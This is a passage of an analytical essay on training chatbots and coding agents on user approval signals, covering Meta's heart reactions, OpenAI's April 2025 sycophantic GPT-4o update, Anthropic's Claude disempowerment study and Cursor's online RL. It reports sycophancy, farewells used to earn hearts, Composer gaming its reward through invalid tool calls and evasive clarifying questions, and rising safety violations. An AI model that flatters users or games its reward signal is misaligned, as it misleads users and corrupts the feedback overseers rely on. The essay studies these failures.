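But a farewell may also cause users to press the heart. They may press it after a warm goodbye and leave, whereas they will probably respond to a question by answering it. In that case, more labels would only confirm that farewells get hearts, and the developer would need other evidence to know that users didn't want the conversation to end.

Saying "bye" more often can explain little of the 28% increase. If every added farewell earned hearts at twice the average rate, raising the share of such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase the overall heart rate by only about 2%. Shorter conversations could explain more, because Han and colleagues counted hearts per message. Suppose one conversation in a hundred ends with a heart and conversations have ten answers on average. The rate is then 0.1% per answer. If the chatbot cut conversations to eight answers,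 the rate would rise by 25% with no additional hearts. Han and colleagues do not report hearts per user, the length of conversations, or whether the new versions increased retention, which was why they had chosen hearts.

Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even a correct one, so the reward model sometimes penalised valid refusals. The team tried to remove such cases from the training data with a small safety classifier, but this helped only marginally, so they relied on the separate safety reward instead. Safety violations still rose from 11.4% to almost 13% in the safety tests. Different weights might have prevented the rise, but Han and colleagues generally found that safety and hearts were negatively correlated.

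One proposed remedy is to reward hearts, which are easier to earn, only when an answer also has a high helpfulness score. A farewell in reply to a clear question would then earn nothing. This depends on the helpfulness model, which was trained on expert annotators' comparisons, giving low scores to misplaced farewells.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began restoring an earlier version on 28 April. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published that week, is OpenAI's most detailed account of what went wrong.

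The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting flattery. The company does not explain how. An added reward can have this effect even if the weights of the existing rewards stay the same, because its scale determines how far training will lower the other rewards to raise the new one. At Meta, the helpfulness score fell even though its weight stayed at 0.7.

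OpenAI's update also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and added more recent data. In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI says each change "may have played a part" in the flattery, and that user feedback "likely" amplified it. To measure the effect of the thumbs reward, OpenAI would have to train the same model with and without it, as Meta did with hearts, but its account includes no such comparison.

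Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report a firmer conclusion in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article that draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They write that OpenAI's teams examined the update and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. But they report that the restored version was also too flattering, and that chief executive Sam Altman had complained about "the last couple of" updates. If the restored version had no thumbs reward, something else must have made it flatter users.

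Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, published in The Wall Street Journal, that GPT-4o learned largely from comparison labels, which are users' choices between two answers. ChatGPT collected millions of these a day. They also report that some employees had warned that relying too heavily on such signals could make the model unsafe. Users who like flattery can reward it by choosing the more flattering answer, just as they can by pressing thumbs-up, so changing the type of label would not have stopped the labels from rewarding flattery.

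Who gives the label may matter more. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, suggests that flattery probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Cheng and colleagues' experiments fit this idea, because people who imagined themselves in a Reddit poster's situation preferred replies defending behaviour that uninvolved users had condemned.

### Why the tests missed the flattery

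OpenAI tested the update on a small share of users before releasing it, and the results were good on thumbs ratings, choices between two answers and product use. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back every day. But a test that counts thumbs ratings cannot show that a model has learned to earn them by flattery, because flattery raises the test score too. Bansal and colleagues had found a milder form of this problem, in which a system's advantage depended on whether people judged it with the same kind of label used in training.

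OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery, although the company's published principles discouraged it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released the update because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

Users outside the test complained within days. Part of the reason may be that flattery that is pleasant in one answer becomes tiresome in every conversation. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, suggests something similar, saying that the update relied too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. However, the complaints came from the most vocal users, who may be no more representative than the people who press thumbs-up. Their complaints were useful because they described what was wrong, which a thumbs-down does not.

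In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had changed how it uses feedback and was trying to measure whether ChatGPT is useful in the long term, as well as whether people like an answer in the moment. That December, Altman told staff to make "better use of user signals", according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*. Tangermann expects this to bring back flattery, but whether it will is unclear from the phrase alone, because a company can use such signals to reward a model, test it or find problems.

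A later use of feedback selects conversations for testing factual accuracy instead of rewarding what people like. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-5.3 Instant in difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. A separate check, not the users' flags, determines which claims are false. The figure may overstate the improvement if the flagged conversations came from the older model, because some of its errors would have happened by chance and would not recur if it answered again.

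Some people sincerely preferred GPT-4o. When OpenAI was about to retire it in February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used it every day, according to Fortune (2026), and some of them felt that newer models did not understand them as well. Their approval shows what they enjoy but not whether it is good for them.

### Ratings of conversations with Claude

Anthropic examined this difference in ratings of its own chatbot, Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) sampled over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 classified each conversation by its "disempowerment potential", meaning whether it could distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgment or take over a personal decision. Examples include Claude confirming that strangers are persecuting the user, declaring the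 user's partner "toxic", and writing every message in a romantic exchange. In a separate sample of ordinary use, severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher share of thumbs-up than the average rated conversation. This held for all three kinds of distortion and across topics. The study didn't assign users to these conversations at random, so it doesn't show that the worrying behaviour caused the approval. Users also rated whole conversations, without seeing a more cautious answer for comparison.

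The result could also reflect who leaves a rating, if satisfied users were more likely to rate these conversations than others. Since the pattern appeared across topics, this difference would have to exist between conversations on the same topic. That is possible if, for example, people are unusually keen to show gratitude after receiving strong support.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that users had acted on what Claude wrote or had come to believe it. When these actions or judgments did not seem to reflect the users' own values, the share of thumbs-up was well below average. Anthropic's summary of the research describes this as a reversal of the favourable ratings users give in the moment. But the signs often included regret, such as users writing "it wasn't me" about a message they had sent. People who express regret are likely to press thumbs-down, so part of the reversal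 follows from how the researchers identified these cases.

Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs-up than average. Some of this also follows from the method, because remarks such as "you've opened my eyes" were counted as signs that a user had adopted a false belief. There is still good reason to expect the difference, because someone who sends a message and gets a hurt reply learns that the message was a mistake, while someone who believes a false theory may never find out. An approval label can reflect only the consequences the user has noticed by the time they give it.

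A reward model's preferences can differ from those in raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test prompts with Claude's help, chosen to draw out disempowering answers, and sampled 32 answers to each. They selected among these using a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting higher-scoring answers barely changed the share of disempowering ones, so this reward model neither strongly encouraged nor prevented them. The grader that classified the answers was noisy, which could have hidden a modest effect.

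Conversations with disempowerment potential became a larger share of the rated sample during 2025, and Sharma and colleagues could not determine why. They suggest that users may have had fewer basic failures to report as models improved, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the ratings. If so, a company that keeps training on its users' labels could get a different reward model even if no user's preferences had changed.

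### Accepting and rejecting code

Cursor's labels come from a decision that users have to make anyway. Its Tab feature suggests an edit as a programmer types, and the programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains on these decisions. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion's chance of acceptance is p, showing it earns on average

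0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

A policy that maximises this reward therefore shows a suggestion only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The developer sets that cut-off by choosing the reward values. For instance, if acceptance gave a reward of 0.85 and rejection gave −0.15, the cut-off would be 15%. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and accounts for the suggestion's size.

Cursor trains the policy directly on the labels, without a reward model. The method needs labels on the current policy's own suggestions, so Cursor releases a new version to users and collects their decisions every 1.5 to 2 hours. If training leads the policy towards an unusual kind of suggestion, users soon accept or reject it, so Cursor doesn't need a reward model to predict how they would react.

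The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both models had the same number of opportunities to make a suggestion, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and rejected fewer. For example, if the old acceptance rate was 30%, users accepted 30 of every 100 old suggestions and rejected 70. The new model would make 79 suggestions in their place, and users would accept about 30 and reject about 49.

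These labels are much less ambiguous than hearts because nearly every displayed suggestion gets one. A programmer who keeps typing has in effect rejected the suggestion, but developers still need a rule for when the programmer does nothing. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment*, which describes an open reconstruction of the method, counts a suggestion as rejected if the user makes other edits or does not press Tab within ten seconds. This rule wrongly records a rejection when a programmer stops to think for longer than that, but such errors are probably much less common than satisfied users who never leave a heart.

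Programmers who accept wrong code have to repair it, so they have a reason to check a suggestion before accepting it. They may still miss errors. The students in Wen and colleagues' experiment had ten minutes to test each program and approved many that were wrong, and someone who accepts a suggestion while typing usually takes far less time. Acceptance also depends on how easy a suggestion is to check, which could favour short, obvious edits over longer ones that would save more work.

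Cursor uses later evidence for Composer, its agent for larger programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that training on users' responses made edits 2.28% more likely to remain in the code and dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less likely. Whether an edit remains is better evidence than whether the user first accepted it, because the user has had time to run the code. This evidence is still incomplete, since an edit with a hidden security flaw can remain for years.

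Composer also learned to avoid negative labels. Cursor originally discarded runs containing an invalid tool call, and training led Composer to make such calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. The discarded runs could not reinforce this behaviour, but training probably kept lowering the probability of other failed attempts on the same tasks, which made invalid calls relatively more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by counting these runs as failures.

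In another case, Composer started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it got no penalty for code it didn't write. For example, if an edit earns 1 when the user keeps it and −1 otherwise, while a question earns 0, asking has a higher expected reward whenever the edit has less than an even chance of being kept. Tab's reward for showing nothing works the same way, but Tab's developers wanted fewer suggestions. Composer's edit rate began to fall steeply, and Cursor changed the reward to stop the decline.

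Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than an automatic test, and that a higher reward must mean a better model if the reward captures what users want. Meta's farewells show why that condition matters. A programmer can often tell within an hour whether an edit helped, but someone who asks for relationship advice may need months to find out whether it helped, and may never learn what different advice would have done. Sending a message that Claude wrote is a practical decision, like pressing Tab, but its results arrive later and are harder to interpret. A decision is therefore more informative than a reaction mainly when the person can check the result before the company records the label.

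Waiting for later results also has drawbacks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues expect agents to work for hours between messages from the user, which would make feedback rarer but let users judge a complete result. Each label would then cover many more actions and give less information about any one of them. Han and colleagues found that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to predict than hearts, and whether a user returns depends on many things besides the answers.

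### What companies choose to publish

Companies decide which results to release. Han and colleagues removed the numbers from their chart of predicted and live rates of heart reactions, so readers can see that the two correlate but not how close they are. Cursor reports its improvements as percentages without giving the original acceptance rate. OpenAI does not say how much weight it gave the thumbs reward. Most of the failures in these accounts are ones the public had already noticed or the company had fixed, so readers cannot estimate how often training on approval goes wrong.

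Meta, OpenAI and Cursor could have learned more from their randomised tests. A company that has randomly assigned users to two versions could ask a sample of them a month later whether they still stand by a decision they made with the chatbot's help. It could also pay independent experts to check a random sample of answers from each version, without telling them which version produced each answer. Sharma and colleagues recommend interviews and randomised trials for their own question. At Meta, adding such checks to the test could have shown whether the users who gave 28% more hearts had received better answers or mostly more cheerful ones.
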